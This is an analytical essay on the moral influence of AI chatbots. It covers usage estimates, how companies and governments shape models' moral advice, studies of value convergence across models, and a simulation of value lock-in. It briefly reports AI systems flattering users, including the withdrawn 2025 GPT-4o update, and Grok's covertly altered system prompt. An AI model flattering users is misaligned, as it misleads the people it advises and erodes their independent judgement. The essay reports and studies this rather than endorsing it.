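An authority that reaches everyone for ten minutes a year may have less influence than one that reaches fewer people every day. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, is the main source for estimating how much time people spend with ChatGPT. In July 2025, about 700 million weekly users sent some 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

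The assumptions behind the table are ten minutes per confession, 45 minutes per civics lesson, 38 weeks of civics lessons a year, and one minute per user message, including reading the reply.

| Contact | Hours per person per year |
|---|---|
| One confession a year | 0.2 |
| One civics lesson a week | 28.5 |
| Average ChatGPT use, all subjects | 22.5 |
| Average ChatGPT use, relationships and personal reflection only | 0.4 |
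| Ten minutes a day discussing personal matters with any chatbot | 61 |

The average user thus spends about 26 minutes a year discussing personal matters with a chatbot. That is more time than a medieval villager spent in confession, but a small fraction of what a pupil spends in civics class. Someone who confides in a chatbot every day spends twice as long doing so as the pupil spends in civics class. If advice from AI changes moral beliefs, it will probably change this minority's beliefs most.

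The figure of 26 minutes is probably too low for moral advice, because moral questions also come up when people ask for other kinds of help. A manager who asks for help with a dismissal letter, for example, may get an opinion on whether the dismissal is fair. The one-minute assumption is a guess, and doubling it would double the result. But in the trials of AI advice, conversations of only a few minutes changed people's judgements, so 26 minutes could be enough to influence them.

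### How a company sets the moral content

A company can influence its adviser's moral views at every stage of development. It first selects and filters an enormous amount of text and trains a model to predict it. When a user asks whether to tell her sister about hidden debts, the model's answer reflects many advice columns, novels and forum posts about family secrets. Societies that have published little online have little influence on that answer.

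Next, the company trains the model to answer the way it wants. It may write principles and have another model grade draft answers against them, so that an answer that leaves the decision to Maria scores higher than one that tells her what to do. It also collects ratings from paid reviewers and users. If they prefer sympathetic answers, training will make the model more sympathetic, whether or not the principles call for this. Finally, the company can add a system prompt to every conversation. This prompt contains instructions that users usually do not see, and the company can change it without retraining the model.

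These later stages can change advice quickly. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A few testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good, so it released the update. It began withdrawing it on 28 April, within days of the release.

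In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about something else. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization. This one change to instructions that users couldn't see altered what Grok told people all over the world. Outsiders noticed within hours because Grok's replies were public posts on the social network X. They might have taken much longer to notice the same change in private conversations.

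OpenAI also earns money when its users decide to buy something. OpenAI reports in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising in ChatGPT now brings in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Its system chooses ads to fit the current conversation and may also use the user's wider activity, depending on the country and the user's settings. OpenAI promises to label the ads, keep them separate from answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT says.

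OpenAI has been more open with its users than Albert of Brandenburg was with the people who bought his indulgences. But users cannot easily check whether the company keeps its promise about answers. It also earns more from advertising when people return often, and people are more willing to return to an adviser that flatters them.

### The companies' written principles

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to hold back on contested moral questions. In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If someone asks for its view on abortion, Claude may decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. This applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear.

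In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to present the strongest arguments for different moral positions, along with the relevant laws and customs. The exception is violations of fundamental human rights, which the models should plainly call wrong.

Both policies resemble the Beutelsbach rule on controversial subjects and have the same weakness, because someone, in this case the company, has to decide what is controversial.

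The companies also try to protect users' independence of mind. Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, though it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for code but does not want to learn programming. Anthropic also suggests that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI forbids its models from steering users towards the models' own agenda, including by emphasizing some facts and omitting others.

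These rules work best against deliberate manipulation. A model with an undetected bias would have nothing to disclose and no hidden agenda, but it could still influence millions of people in the same direction.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans to apply a revised version from 2027. However, human control over a model does not ensure that its users think independently, because a model could obey every order to stop and still make them more dependent on its opinions.

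Principles do not guarantee conduct. Leading AI models often flatter users, although their makers say they do not want this.

### What governments require

In China the government decides much of what AI systems may say about politics. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public there have had to uphold the "core socialist values". These twelve official values include patriotism, honesty and friendliness, as well as democracy and the rule of law as the Communist Party understands them. The rules also ban content that encourages people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

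A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes how to test compliance. A company should compile at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. The model should also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of acceptable questions, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

Chinese companies all have to meet the same requirements, so competition among them produces little political variety. Most people would accept many of the twelve values, but, as with Japan's Imperial Rescript, the sound advice may lend credibility to the political loyalty taught alongside it.

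The United States has no comparable rule for AI systems in general. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under this order, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order to their contracts.

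The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers. Neutrality is also hard to define without taking sides. The order itself treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers, a view Americans disagree about. A federal rule on every model's answers would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, the basis of the *Barnette* ruling on flag salutes, though how far the amendment protects those answers is unsettled.

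### Do models from different companies agree?

If rival advisers have the same values, choosing between them gives users little protection from errors they share. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Growth First, Care Second?* with 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit forums on careers, friendship, and men's and women's questions. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city for a more fulfilling life or staying in a small town for stability.

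GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the labels into four broad values: growth, achievement, security and connection. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose one option in every dilemma. For each pair of values, they calculated a winning rate, how often a model picks one value when the two conflict. A value's overall score is the average of its three winning rates. For example, if growth beat connection in 60% of their conflicts, security in 55% and achievement in 50%, it would score 55%.

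All three models gave connection the lowest score. Growth scored higher than both connection and security, but the difference between growth and achievement could have been due to chance. The models adapted somewhat to the subject, giving security more weight in the women's forum than in career advice. But the three models, one Chinese and two American, had much the same priorities, so competition between countries may not produce much variety either.

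These results call for caution because Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with those of people facing the same dilemmas, so the models may simply share a preference most people have. One of the three models also labelled the values. More than half of the dilemmas came from the women's forum. Each model had to choose without giving reasons, whereas a real adviser would usually discuss both options.

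Kirgis used a questionnaire about moral values and found that models differed in their moral foundations. This seems to contradict this result, but models that answer the questionnaire differently could still give the same advice when someone asks whether to take a job far from a friend. For Maria, it matters more whether advisers would tell her the same thing than how they answer a questionnaire.

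### Do users become more alike?

A simple calculation shows how advice could reduce differences between people. Suppose views on some moral question range from 0 to 100, with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. Everyone consults an adviser whose own answer is A and moves a tenth of the way towards it:

new view = 0.9 × old view + 0.1 × A

If everyone has the same adviser, the standard deviation of views falls by a tenth, to 18. The table compares this with two rival advisers, one at 60 and one at 20. Its last row assumes that views follow a bell curve.

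| Who advises people | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|
| One adviser for everyone | 18.0 |
| Two rivals, with people assigned to them at random | 18.1 |
| Two rivals, with each person using the one closer to their own view | 19.6 |

A rival adviser hardly protects diversity if people pick an adviser for reasons unrelated to their views, such as which one came with their phone. Diversity survives much better if people choose an adviser that agrees with them, but such an adviser is less likely to correct their mistakes.

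Experiments support part of this picture. In the trials by Lyu and colleagues, people moved towards whichever moral theory their adviser favoured, so a population using only one of the two advisers would presumably become more alike. In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write short texts, some with an AI model suggesting words as they typed. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. That loss of variety was in how people wrote about their culture, not in their moral beliefs.

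Researchers have not established whether years of ordinary use of AI advisers make people's moral views more alike. That would require following similar users and non-users over time, and such matches are hard to find because the two groups differ in many other ways.

Greater agreement among people is not always bad. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that short conversations with an AI model reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months. Their beliefs presumably became more like other people's because they became more accurate.

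### A model of people and their assistants

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, uses mathematics and computer simulation to explore what might happen over a longer period. The model contains no data from real users, so its results follow from its assumptions.

Each simulated person has values V and a personal assistant with an estimate M of those values. At every step, the assistant moves its estimate towards the person's present values at a learning rate λ:

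new M = M + λ(V − M)

The person's values change for four reasons. They vary slightly at random, and they move towards the average of the person's friends. They move towards the assistant's estimate with strength α, because people come to trust an assistant that seems to understand them. They also move with strength w towards E, the values that work best in the person's present social and economic conditions. Leaving out friends and random variation gives

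new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

This creates a feedback loop in which the assistant learns its user's values and strengthens them by reflecting them back. If conditions change, the assistant steers the user back towards their earlier values.

Suppose E moves by a small amount v at every step. It follows from the two equations that the person's values eventually lag behind E by a constant distance:

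lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With invented values of v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant lags by 0.1. An assistant with a pull of α = 0.2 that learns slowly (λ = 0.1) triples the lag to 0.3. If it learns faster (λ = 0.5), the lag is 0.14. An assistant that never updates is worse still, because if conditions change once and then stay the same, its user will only ever get a third of the way to the new values. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in and recommend assistants that adapt as their users change.

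The model also includes a "trust trap", in which people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values, whether or not those values still suit the world. A person and an assistant can therefore keep agreeing while both fall further behind a changing world.

The model's most important limitation for moral questions is that E is not moral truth. In South Carolina in 1850, the values that best suited a planter's social and economic conditions included approval of slavery. An assistant that slowed his adjustment to those conditions might have done some good. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that people ought to adapt, and they acknowledge that resisting society is sometimes a moral duty.

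The simulated assistants also have no values of their own, since each one learns only from its user. They can keep people from changing, and so tend to preserve old disagreements, but they do not push everyone towards one company's view. Suppose instead that every assistant held the same fixed view, and that two communities lived under different conditions. With the same invented numbers, the difference between the communities' values would shrink to a third of what it would be without assistants.

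Institutions such as schools, courts and employers have no separate part in these equations. They could help to determine E, but users and assistants cannot change it. In reality, employers may rewrite their rules when staff opinions change, and may use the same AI systems to do so. The conditions that are supposed to correct people's values would then partly reflect what the advisers had already taught. Institutions, users and AI could reinforce one another's norms, but how strongly they would do so is unknown.

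### Differences from past instructors

Use of AI advisers is mostly voluntary, which limits what a company can teach. A ministry could teach every student its preferred view of elections, but only 8% of American adults asked chatbots about American elections. However, people often do not choose an AI system for its moral views. They use it at work or for homework, and later start asking it about their private lives.

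Competition lets people switch advisers if one company's advice becomes intolerable. People can also download some models, and no company can change a copy that somebody already has. Switching is easiest for people who know something is wrong. A German Jehovah's Witness in 1937 could see that the regime was hostile to him, whereas a user whose adviser is slightly biased may be quite content.

AI advisers can be corrected far faster than past instructors. A century passed between the Holy Office's defence of slave trading in 1866 and the Second Vatican Council's condemnation of slavery, while OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update within days. Users complained about that update because the flattery was absurd, but they are less likely to complain about an error they share, and a company may mistake the right answer for a fault. A company, or a government with power over it, can also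 use the same speed to replace good advice with bad for everyone at once. Premise F3, that AI advisers concentrate the same kind of power that past instructors held, is therefore better supported for speed than for compulsion.

Outside researchers can examine AI advisers in a way that nobody could examine confessors, by putting 10,000 dilemmas to a model in an afternoon and publishing the answers. They cannot easily see the advice that real users receive after months of conversation, when the model may be drawing on information stored about them. The companies hold those records, and there are good privacy reasons not to publish them.

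Outsiders also have difficulty measuring the effect of an update. If a company changes everyone's adviser on the same day, researchers have no comparison group like the one China's staggered introduction of textbooks provided. Companies often try an update on a random sample of users first, so they could find out whether it changes people's moral views. If they introduced changes to an adviser's moral principles in different regions at different times and announced the dates, independent researchers could find out too.
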